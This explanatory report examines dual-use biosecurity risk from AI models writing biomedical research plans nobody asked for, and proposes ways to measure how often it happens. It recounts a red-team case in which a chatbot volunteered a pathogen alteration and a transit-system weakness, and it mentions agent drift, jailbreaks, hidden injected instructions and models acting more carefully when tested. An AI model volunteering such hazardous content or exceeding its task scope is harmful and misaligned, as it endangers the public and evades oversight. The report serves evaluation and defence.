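# Dual-use risk from biomedical research plans that AI models write without being asked

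## Dual-use research and AI-written research plans

Dual-use research serves a good purpose, but someone could also use its results or methods to cause harm. The US National Academies' 2017 report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* traces the idea to defence policy, where it meant work with both civilian and military applications and nuclear physics was the classic example. Biologists took up the idea later. After the anthrax letters of 2001, funders, universities and journals began to argue over which experiments need extra review before they start and which findings need it before publication. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write detailed plans for biomedical research, and some of what they write goes beyond what the user requested.

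Taken literally, "dual use" covers almost everything in the life sciences, since most knowledge of how an infection works would help both a doctor and an attacker. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, therefore defined a narrower class, *dual-use research of concern*. The board's definition, which the National Academies reproduce, covers research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply against public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The official 2012 wording, in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, adds that the threat must be significant and its potential consequences broad. For AI-written plans, the most important words in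 the definition are "directly", which excludes work whose misuse would need several further discoveries, and "knowledge", which means that a document can qualify even when no dangerous material is present.

Dual-use research is uncommon in practice. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes two screening exercises by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health. In one, reviewers flagged 2.9% of 3,444 annual progress summaries as having some dual-use potential. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 registration documents as possibly of concern, but a closer reading of the flagged documents found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public.

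When reviewers assess a text rather than a laboratory, they worry about *information hazards*, which are risks from the spread of true information. Nobody has found a clear test for these hazards. In a 2003 joint statement, which the National Academies quote, the editors of major life-science journals accepted that some information is too risky to publish but admitted that "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". For example, Holtcamp describes a botany student's 1943 thesis on chemicals that hasten flowering, which military researchers later used to develop a defoliant. The thesis contained nothing about warfare, and a reviewer looking for dual use would probably have approved it.

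### The influenza dispute of 2011–12

The case that shaped current thinking began in late 2011, when two research groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how avian influenza might come to spread between mammals. The public-health rationale for the work was that health officials already feared the virus would acquire this ability in nature. The government consulted the advisory board, and in December all 23 members recommended that the journals publish only after removing key details, which researchers with a legitimate need could obtain separately. The board could not legally require this, but the journals and the authors agreed, though *Science* wanted a written plan for how the restricted access would work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both lead authors, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this type. *The Evolution of United States Governance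 Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that they did not declare the pause over until a year later.

The papers were never redacted. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication, and in March the board examined revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. Members had come to see the work as less dangerous than it first appeared. But one member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The National Academies add that the government could not compel anyone to withhold the redacted text.

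Critics and defenders of the two papers still disagree about whether the experiments should have gone ahead, but there is less dispute about when to intervene. Holtcamp observes that once a manuscript exists, controlling its spread is virtually impossible, and a journal editor may be unable to judge the security risk. By the time of submission, researchers have usually shared much of the content at meetings and with colleagues. The National Academies concluded that intervening early is more appropriate than intervening at publication and likely to be more effective. Since 2012, US policy has tried to catch work at the proposal stage, when the document available for review is the research plan.

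### What a research plan contains

A research plan states a scientific aim and the methods, steps and resources for reaching it. For example, a student might ask a model for a plan to test whether baker's yeast raises dough faster with honey or with table sugar. A competent answer gives the aim and a reason to expect a difference. It lists materials and quantities, puts the steps in order, and includes a control, such as dough with no sweetener. It specifies how to measure the rise, how often, and how many repeats are needed to distinguish a real effect from chance. A good answer also explains what to do if the experiment fails. If no dough rises, for instance, the student should test the yeast in warm water before changing anything else.

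Every fact in that answer is in a cookery book or a school textbook. The plan adds selection by picking one question out of many and one method out of several, and by listing the mistakes to expect. Someone could have looked up each fact separately, but would still have needed to know which facts to look up. A plan on a hazardous subject can therefore carry risk before any lab work begins, even when all its facts are public. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue this for AI output in general. They describe information that shortens the path to a high-consequence biological risk as a "blueprint" that, once public, is available to people beyond the reach of any rule on ordering DNA.

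The comparison with the influenza papers is limited because those papers reported experiments that had worked, while a plan only proposes work and may be wrong. An error in a fluent, confident plan wastes as much of a malicious reader's time as an honest one's. Other things equal, an untested plan therefore warrants less alarm than a finished paper on the same subject. How much less depends on how often such plans turn out to be sound.

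### From idea to result

Research moves from an idea to a plan, then to materials, laboratory work and a result. Misuse follows a similar course. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical "biorisk chain" that starts with a person's intention, then moves to a biological idea, biological data such as a genome, and a living product that someone must culture and test. The chain ends in release, and a break at any link prevents the harm.

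Text helps most at the beginning of the chain, where it can suggest an idea and make up nearly the whole of a plan. It helps less with materials, because a plan can name what to buy but cannot supply the money, the permit or the supplier's consent. In the laboratory, the main limit is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. An experienced baker knows by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, but the instruction "knead until elastic" is of little use to someone who has never felt elastic dough. Laboratory work requires many similar judgements, such as whether a culture looks healthy or whether a faint result is real. Peppin and colleagues cite rough estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make and release a harmful agent.

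Pannu and colleagues also count tacit knowledge among the barriers to an attack, but they reported in 2024 that this barrier was falling. Researchers could already rent automated laboratories and run them remotely, and models could direct laboratory robots. An agent, a model that uses tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment to carry out a task over many steps, may take over some of the manual work that a plan once left to its reader. Even without robots, a user can ask a chatbot why a step failed, which isn't possible with a printed protocol. Only laboratory trials can establish whether this help makes up for missing experience.

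### Language models and biological design models

Two kinds of AI enter this chain at different points. General-purpose models work mainly in language and contribute information and planning. Biological design models train on biological data and work with sequences or molecular structures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known of the wider family. The worry about design models is that someone might use one to make something that nature has not produced. This is no longer only hypothetical, as a podcast from the research organisation RAND (2026) mentions work in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, of a kind that infects bacteria and not people.

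Peppin and colleagues would focus safety work on models built or tuned for biology rather than on general-purpose models as a class. That is sensible for novel designs but not for research plans, which are prose that general-purpose models can write. These models can also go further beyond what the user asked for. A structure predictor returns a structure, while a chatbot given an open question can answer it, extend it, propose a follow-up study and describe how to run it. The division between the two kinds of model is also becoming less sharp, since language models can now operate design tools for a user. Pannu and colleagues noted that no study at the time had tested what such combinations add to the risk.

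### Ability, habit and added value

Discussions of AI-written plans tend to treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence: whether the model can write a sound plan on a hazardous subject, whether it does so without being asked, and whether the plan gives its reader anything they could not already have found.

Evaluators can test a model's ability to write a research plan by asking for one and having specialists judge it. To measure how often the model volunteers material, they need to give it many ordinary requests and count how often its answers go beyond what was asked. Both measurements are needed because a highly capable model could volunteer nothing, while another model could volunteer a great deal that is all wrong or trivial.

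The value a model adds is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Peppin and colleagues describe an early exercise that lacked this comparison. Students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the investigators concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, without checking how far the students would have got with a search engine. RAND then randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the second group's plans did not score significantly higher. An OpenAI study with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, also found no statistically significant uplift.

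Those trials were small, and they used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about current ones. Pannu and colleagues point out that in the OpenAI study, experts with the model had better accuracy scores on all five measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. This result is compatible with no effect or with a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. A more lasting limitation of the design is that the investigators gave participants a harmful goal at the start, so the trials measured help for someone who already knew what to ask. They could not detect whether a model would introduce a hazardous idea to someone who had none.

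### Why unrequested content is a separate problem

Unrequested output is content outside the task scope, which is what the user's request and the instructions of the operator (the business that deploys the model) cover on a reasonable reading. It can be useful, as when a model points out a missing experimental control, and a model that answered only the literal question would be a poor scientific assistant. Unrequested output becomes a problem when it is hazardous, because most of the usual protections depend on somebody having asked for the hazardous content.

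The request looks harmless. Suppose the student with the yeast had asked just as innocently about a disease, and the answer had outlined a study that a biosecurity specialist would want to see first. A safeguard that checks only incoming requests would miss the problem, and so would an investigator who later searched the records for suspicious users.

The user may also not realize that the plan has dual-use risks. The National Academies found that most life scientists have little awareness of biosecurity issues, and Holtcamp mentions a journal editor who had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Many chatbot users have less training than either. They may paste the plan into a shared document, send it to a colleague or post it online without the hesitation a specialist would feel. They may also try to follow it in good faith but without the right containment. This is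 why Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to judge a model by the likelihood of large-scale harm "regardless of human intent".

Finally, when an AI model writes a research plan without being asked, nobody has decided to start research. Oversight happens when someone makes a decision, such as when a scientist applies for money, an institution approves a project, or an editor accepts a paper. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, requires investigators to assess a proposal before they submit it for federal funding. Such a plan has no applicant, and the user, who is best placed to report it, may not have read all of it.

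An unrequested plan probably does less harm on average than a requested one. An honest user who receives a hazardous paragraph by accident will in most cases do nothing with it, whereas someone who asks for one may well have a use in mind. But RAND counts motivational barriers, alongside technical and operational ones, among those that AI might lower for a would-be attacker. An idea that arrives unprompted affects motivation, before there is any plan or purchase for anyone to notice.

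## How to tell whether a plan was unrequested, and how often it happens

Evaluators need to see the user's request to tell whether a plan was unrequested. Requests are rarely exact, so it works better to grade each passage of an output by how far it goes beyond the request. Someone who types "help me design my experiment" leaves many decisions to the model, and almost any useful reply will contain sentences the user never specified. If evaluators counted all of those as unrequested, the term would cover most of what chatbots write.

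### Grading by distance

Details that the task needs are the closest to what the user requested, even if the user didn't mention them. If a physiology student asks for a plan to test whether caffeine raises resting heart rate, a competent answer says how long the volunteers should sit still before each reading and how long to wait after the drink. The student mentioned neither, but the plan would fail without them. A very short request can require many such details. *Claude accelerates protein design*, a page by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a model that received a contract laboratory's raw chemistry files and a two-sentence prompt. In about 20 minutes it returned finished results, with a purity figure of 96.4% against the laboratory's own 96.33%. The prompt specified hardly any of that analysis, but all of it was within the scope of the task, so the length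 of an answer is a poor guide to whether it went too far.

An adjacent addition stays on the subject but goes beyond what the user asked. The caffeine answer, for example, might end by proposing a second study on whether the same volunteers sleep worse. A judge can identify an addition by deleting the passage and checking whether the remaining text still answers the request in full. Users often welcome such additions.

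Delegated choices arise when an agent has a broad goal and must settle the specifics itself. For example, a researcher might give an agent a public data set of daily step counts and ask it to find something interesting. The agent decides to ask whether people walk less in the week after the clocks change, and writes a plan to test it. On a reasonable reading, the plan is within the scope of the researcher's request, but no person chose the question. This is the hardest grade to judge. A useful test is whether the researcher could have foreseen the subject from the goal and the materials supplied. A study of walking habits easily passes this test, but a plan to trace and telephone the people in the data set would fail it.

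An unrequested plan is easiest to identify when it is unrelated to the task. For example, a dentist asks a model to correct the references in a manuscript on plaque, and the reply also contains a plan for studying sleep in shift workers.

Judges should grade each passage rather than the whole answer, since one answer can contain all four grades. They should also assess how far a passage strays from the request separately from how dangerous it is. An unrelated paragraph about shift workers strays far but is only a nuisance. If the task needed a hazardous detail, the request itself was hazardous, and the ordinary safeguards against harmful requests apply. Delegated choices and adjacent additions deserve the most attention in biosecurity, because a reader can easily mistake them for ordinary helpfulness.

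### Why a model might go beyond the request

The simplest explanation for unrequested material is a vague request. If the user doesn't specify the subject, the organism or the method, the model has to choose it. The evidence for this cause is good, though it comes from harmless work. In Anthropic's enzyme search, described below, scientists gave a general instruction and the agents chose most of the details. If vagueness is the cause, a more precise request should reduce or eliminate the unrequested material.

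Training may also reward thoroughness. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of competing answers, and raters tend to prefer the fuller one. Models tuned this way learn to add next steps, alternatives and offers of further help, as any regular user will recognise. This is decent evidence that models add related material without being asked on everyday subjects. It is much weaker evidence about hazardous biology, because the same training also teaches models to be cautious there, and it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. A developer could find out by comparing a model before and after this stage of training, but outsiders usually have access only to the finished version.

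In long tasks, an agent may also drift from the request. An agent that works for hours divides its goal into smaller ones, and each new step follows from the last step more than from the original request. The agent may also lose a limit stated at the start when it condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns that agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak oversight may take dangerous initiatives that their supervisors neither requested nor expected, but it describes this as a future risk and reports no instance of it. Evaluators could check for drift by grading at regular intervals how far the output is from the request. If that distance does not grow, drift is not the cause.

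The last possible cause is material already in the context, which includes earlier turns, uploaded files, search results and the operator's instructions. If a user uploads a long review article and asks only about its statistics, the reply may discuss another part of it. This digression looks spontaneous to a judge who sees only the final question. Some of the material may also be hostile, as when a web page contains hidden instructions for any model that processes it. In that case, someone other than the user requested the content. Evaluators can test for this cause by removing the material and running the task again.

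These causes can act together, and a reader can seldom tell from a single transcript which of them were involved. They need different remedies, though. Clearer instructions help with vague requests and closer supervision helps with drift, but neither does much about a habit the model acquired in training.

### A biosecurity expert's account

The best-known testimony about unrequested detail comes from David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University. He is one of a small group of specialists who stress-test chatbots for AI companies, and he described one test to the New York Times in April 2026. According to a summary by SFist, a San Francisco news site, the chatbot described a dangerous alteration to a known pathogen and then pointed out a weakness in a transit system as part of a hypothetical release. It gave some of the steps without being asked. "It was answering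 questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said. The company added safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient.

By the grading above, these were adjacent additions. Relman had already raised the subject by testing for hazardous output, and the chatbot extended it. His account shows that this can happen at least once. It matters that the additions surprised an expert, because if a chatbot supplies the questions as well as the answers, lack of expertise is less of an obstacle to someone with a harmful aim.

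The account cannot show how often this happens, or whether it happens to people who ask about something innocent. A tester tries to produce bad outputs and reports the most alarming ones, and there is no count of the sessions in which this did not happen. Relman's reaction does not establish that the additions would have worked. SFist also reports that chatbots sometimes gave sensitive information after users used known techniques to get round restrictions. An output obtained that way is weak evidence of unprompted behaviour, so a test report has to record exactly what the tester typed.

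Relman is not alone in this. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Times that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and other researchers confirmed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. They may be right about uplift, but a chatbot can offer public information without being asked, so their reply doesn't settle whether the outputs were unrequested.

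### Anthropic's enzyme search

The most detailed public example of agents deciding the details of their work themselves comes from ordinary molecular biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes this as an early result from a research group formed that spring, achieved "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists have turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system with a distinctive pattern of repeated DNA, into a widely used gene-editing tool.

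The scientists were interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, they prompted Claude to search a massive database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples". Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the agents received five known reverse transcriptases to start from, and that Anthropic did not publish its precise prompts. According to *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the scientists also told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme.

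About 950 agents using the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21 hours and wrote their own search software. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, the agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases, listed about 3,500 candidates and picked 20 for detailed reports. Anthropic said in a statement that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

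A supervising agent told another agent to check a stretch of DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of these enzymes. According to SMARTmania, the instructions did not mention repeated DNA. The second agent processed the stretch as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and flagged a short motif that recurred at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and the scientific literature, and filed a report for human review. People then did the laboratory work and found that cells make a set of short RNA molecules from the repeated region, but they have not established what the system does or shown that the enzyme is active. The work has not passed peer review.

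The agents had the goal of finding something interesting, and they chose to focus on repeats without being instructed to. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that the agents had a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which he called a real shift from asking a model to analyse a particular data set. Given the same freedom on a hazardous subject, an agent could reach a finding that its operators had not foreseen and might not have approved.

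Within days a computational biologist disputed the claim. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes and their associated molecules for four years. According to Zimmer, Mestre first came across them in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had advised filed a patent that covered them and named him as a co-inventor. His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude heavily, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes with the model. He and his colleagues had also analysed the viral RNA data that Anthropic's agents retrieved a year later to support their finding. The Times reviewed messages, figures and conversations with Claude, which seemed to confirm that the model had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in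 San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew of these systems.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, but claimed that the array of repeats and a partner protein associated with the enzyme were new.

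Mestre offered CNN two explanations, though he does not claim to have proof. Information about his group's work might have entered the model through training, or the search might have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives some support to that view by pointing out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and other domain experts. Scripps News also notes that separate groups commonly reach the same result by honest work.

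The dispute shows that anyone judging whether a plan was unrequested has to rule out the prompt, the examples supplied with it, later human steering and the training data before crediting a specific choice to the agent. The complete prompts and logs would settle much of the question of whether humans directed the choice, but only the developer can check what went into training. If an agent produced a hazardous plan under a similarly broad goal, its operators would face the same argument over who chose the subject, with more at stake than scientific credit.

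### Closer cases

Neither of these episodes involved a complete hazardous plan written for someone who had asked for something else. Homeland Security Newswire reports no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological-weapons project, obtaining materials for one or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. A project leaves purchases and equipment behind, but an unrequested plan may exist only in a chat with a user who does not recognise it. The absence of public cases is therefore stronger evidence that such projects have not happened than that such plans have not been written. A closer case would most likely appear in an incident report or in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. Agents have acted outside their assigned tasks in several tests in 2026, though in fields other than biology.

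Most of the biological misuse that developers report starts with the user. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment in which Anthropic disclosed five potential cases, found between December and August, of people using its models in ways that could support weapons development. In two of them, researchers sought help with gain-of-function work, which enhances pathogens to study them. Anthropic concluded that safeguarding such content will require signals about accounts and institutions that help verify whether a user is legitimate. Those signals would be of little use against unrequested output, because legitimate users can receive it too.

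### A test procedure

Testimony and single episodes cannot give a rate. For that, evaluators have to set ordinary tasks many times over and count.

Evaluators should first save the operator's instructions, every message, all uploaded files and search results, every use of a tool, and the exact model version and its settings. They need the files to rule out that something in the context prompted the plan, and the version to repeat the test after an update. For groups of agents, the record also has to include the messages between them, and it soon becomes too large for anyone to read. The enzyme search used more than 210 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. One person reading at ordinary speed would need roughly five working years to get through that much text, so in tests of this size people can check only a sample, or the passages that a program picks out.

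Two people should then judge the scope of each output independently. Each should first read only the request and the materials and write down what a reasonable person would expect in reply, then read the output and grade its passages. If they read the output first, a fluent answer will tend to make its contents seem natural. A third person can settle disagreements. These judges decide only whether the content was requested. Outside experts later score how dangerous and how sound it is.

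When unrequested plans are rare, judges can seem to agree more than they do. If two judges each flag three of 1,000 outputs, and never the same one, they agree on 994 outputs (99.4%) without agreeing on a single unrequested plan. Evaluators should report how many of the flagged outputs both judges flagged. False alarms are just as serious a problem. Judges who wrongly flag one ordinary output in 200 will produce about five false alarms in 1,000 runs, which could easily outnumber the real events.

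Each task needs many runs, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In biology, the tools add variation. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes the infrastructure for retrieving and checking biological data as often brittle and inconsistent. One run may find a database entry that another misses, and the two may then proceed differently. Evaluators also need many tasks. Suppose they run ten tasks 100 times each and see three events, all on one task. The average rate is 0.3%, but it is more informative to report a rate of about 3% on that task and no events on the other nine.

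Evaluators can test whether clearer instructions help by repeating the runs with an explicit limit on scope, such as a line telling the model to answer only the question and propose no further studies. The judges should not know which version they are grading. If the additions disappear, an operator has an easy remedy, although it will also remove some additions that users value. If they persist, the user's wording is not the main problem. Small counts make this comparison unreliable. If three events occurred across 1,000 runs with the limit and 1,000 without it, all three would fall in the runs without it about one time in eight even if the limit had no effect.

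Finally, evaluators should ask for the same kind of plan directly, in a closed setting, to separate the model's propensity from its ability. Suppose a model volunteers no plans in 1,000 runs. If it also writes a poor plan when asked, the lack of volunteered plans may reflect ignorance and could change in a more capable version. If it writes a good plan when asked, the lack of volunteered plans is evidence about its propensity. If it refuses, its ability remains unknown, because a model may decline to write something it could write well. Only someone with access to a version without the usual restrictions can find out. The worst combination would be a model that refuses a direct request but volunteers the same content in response to an innocent one.

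Most tests of how often a model writes unrequested plans can use harmless subjects, such as caffeine or hay fever, so that the outputs aren't dangerous. The rate may be different for hazardous subjects, so some tasks have to be closer to those subjects. Specialists should choose these tasks and control who reads the outputs.

### From a few events to a rate

Suppose that evaluators run 300 sessions and see no unrequested plan. The true rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If each session has a probability *p* of producing such a plan, the chance of 300 clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance at 5% and solving gives

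*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after *n* runs without an event, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by *n*.

With three events in 1,000 runs, the best estimate is 0.3%. The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and here it runs from −0.04% to 0.64%. A negative rate is impossible, and the error arises because the method works badly when events are rare. The Wilson interval avoids it. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

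[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 1,000, this becomes (0.00492 ± 0.00390) / 1.00384, or 0.10% to 0.88%. The upper limit is almost nine times the lower one.

Even these small percentages can add up to many cases in a widely used product. The table applies four invented test results to 10 million sessions of the same kind.

| Test result | Best estimate | 95% range | Affected sessions in 10 million |
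|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% | up to 1% | up to about 100,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.10% to 0.88% | about 10,000 to 88,000 |
| 30 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.21% to 0.43% | about 21,000 to 43,000 |
| 0 in 30,000 | 0% | up to 0.01% | up to about 1,000 |

A small test with no events is thus compatible with more affected sessions than a larger test with three events. Small tests also miss problems easily. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of 300 sessions would have about a 41% chance of finding no events. If the true rate were one in 10,000, that chance would be 97%, even though 1,000 in every 10 million sessions would be affected.

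If a scientist holds 200 such sessions in a year, and each independently has a 0.3% chance of producing an unrequested plan, the scientist has about a 45% chance of receiving at least one. That chance would be just under 20% at the low end of the Wilson range and more than 80% at the high end.

### Why real use may differ

The calculation assumes that real sessions resemble the test sessions, which they may not. The interval covers only sampling error. It does not account for evaluators testing the wrong thing, and a larger sample would not correct that.

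The number of unrequested plans depends heavily on what people use the model for, and most users of a general-purpose model are not planning biomedical research. If one session in 100 is of the kind tested, 10 million sessions include 100,000 relevant ones, and a rate of 0.3% gives about 300 unrequested plans, with a range from roughly 100 to 880. Most of those would presumably be as harmless as the study of sleep and caffeine. To estimate the number of hazardous plans, evaluators would have to multiply that total by the share that specialists judge to be of concern, which is also uncertain.

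Test conversations also tend to be short and tidy. Real users change the subject, upload entire folders and return to the same conversation for weeks, which makes drift and stray context more likely. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave more carefully. The model tested may also differ from the one the public uses. Finkelstein guesses that Anthropic's scientists ran their enzyme search on models without safeguards, and if so, members of the public who gave Claude the same task could get a different result. Public products normally have further protections, such as output classifiers, which are programs that flag or block hazardous text, so a model can write such plans more often than users receive them.

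A developer can narrow the gap by sampling real sessions, with privacy protections, and having judges grade them in the same way. This gives the right mix of subjects and users, but it cannot show what a model would have written under a different instruction. Many users will also object to strangers reading their conversations. Shipman told Zimmer that people in his field were already asking whether Anthropic trains on their prompts. If worried scientists move their most sensitive work elsewhere, as Mestre says he is doing, the sample will lose some of the sessions that evaluators most need to see.

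## What expert ratings of AI-written research plans have found

The evidence on whether AI-written research plans are sound comes from studies in which specialists rated ideas and plans that models had written on request rather than unprompted, nearly always on harmless subjects. The specialists scored how new, feasible or promising each proposal looked, but not how dangerous it was. Only one study tested whether the ideas worked.

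### Novelty on paper

The first large comparison came from language processing, the branch of computer science behind chatbots. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors in a model's answers. An AI system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it generated 4,000 rough ideas, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so in a tournament. The researchers and the AI system followed the same template, covering the problem, the method, step-by-step experiments and a fallback plan. A model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style to hide who had written it.

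Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals blind, on scales from 1 to 10. They gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, so their scores are first impressions. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out. A biosecurity assessor needs to give feasibility more weight than excitement or novelty, because a plan that nobody can carry out is of little use to an attacker.

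The human proposals were also not the writers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals had won a tournament and were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human proposals.

### After the experiments

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a randomly assigned proposal on it, without being told who had written it. Twenty-four of the proposals came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and reporting the results in a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table compares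 the projects' average scores out of 10 with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. Both groups went from proposal to paper, so the change of format cannot explain why the AI ideas fell further. The AI ideas lost their lead and finished behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

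Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In both groups, the people doing the work made about three changes per project, all to experimental details. In six AI projects, they replaced an expensive proposed study using human judges with automatic scoring. Si and colleagues removed those six projects from the analysis and still found that ratings dropped more for AI ideas.

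Scores before execution mostly predicted scores afterwards only weakly. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers had initially found most exciting even tended to score somewhat lower on excitement later. These experiments needed only computers, whereas a biomedical plan also depends on materials and manual skill, so it has more ways to fail. Only laboratory trials can show how much wider the gap between scores before and after execution is for biomedical plans.

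### How hard novelty is to judge

Reviewers who are not looking for copied work can miss it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, all on language processing and AI. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly modified version of the 2024 system, which cost much less to run because it generated 500 rough ideas per topic instead of 4,000. The other 14 were examples that other researchers had published to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point.

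Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 and kept that score after the investigators checked with the earlier papers' authors. The share rises to 36% if cases in which those authors could not be reached are included. The experts found only two documents completely original. The confirmed cases included two of the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had made public.

The experts were told to look for copying, which probably raised these figures. They also examined no human proposals, so the study cannot show that models copy more than people do. It still shows that a respectable novelty score is weak evidence of originality. Passing the system's own plagiarism check was also weak evidence, because the check removed only about 1% of proposals and passed the documents that scored 5.

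In biosecurity, a borrowed method weakens the claim that a model has added new knowledge. But an unoriginal plan is not necessarily safe, and it may be more likely to work because somebody has already tried the method and published the result.

Experts differ widely over what is new, even when no copying is involved. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) re-examines the novelty scores for 98 of the proposals from 2024. Two reviewers of the same proposal differed by 1.80 points on average and gave the same score only 19.6% of the time. The AI proposals' lead in novelty was 0.8 points, less than half the average disagreement between reviewers. Averaging more than 100 reviews can reveal a lead of that size, but a score for one proposal from two or three people is only a rough indication of its novelty. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that 67 of the 98 proposals had only two ratings.

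Experts may find it easier to compare two proposals than to score one. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts judged which of two proposals was more original and agreed on 13 of the 15 pairs they both saw. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 62% to 96%.

### Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own papers

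The largest study covers biology and medicine as well as chemistry and the social sciences. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. Of these, 68% were in biology and 20% in medicine. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, leaving out the authors' answer. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses, and each paper's author received five clearly different ones.

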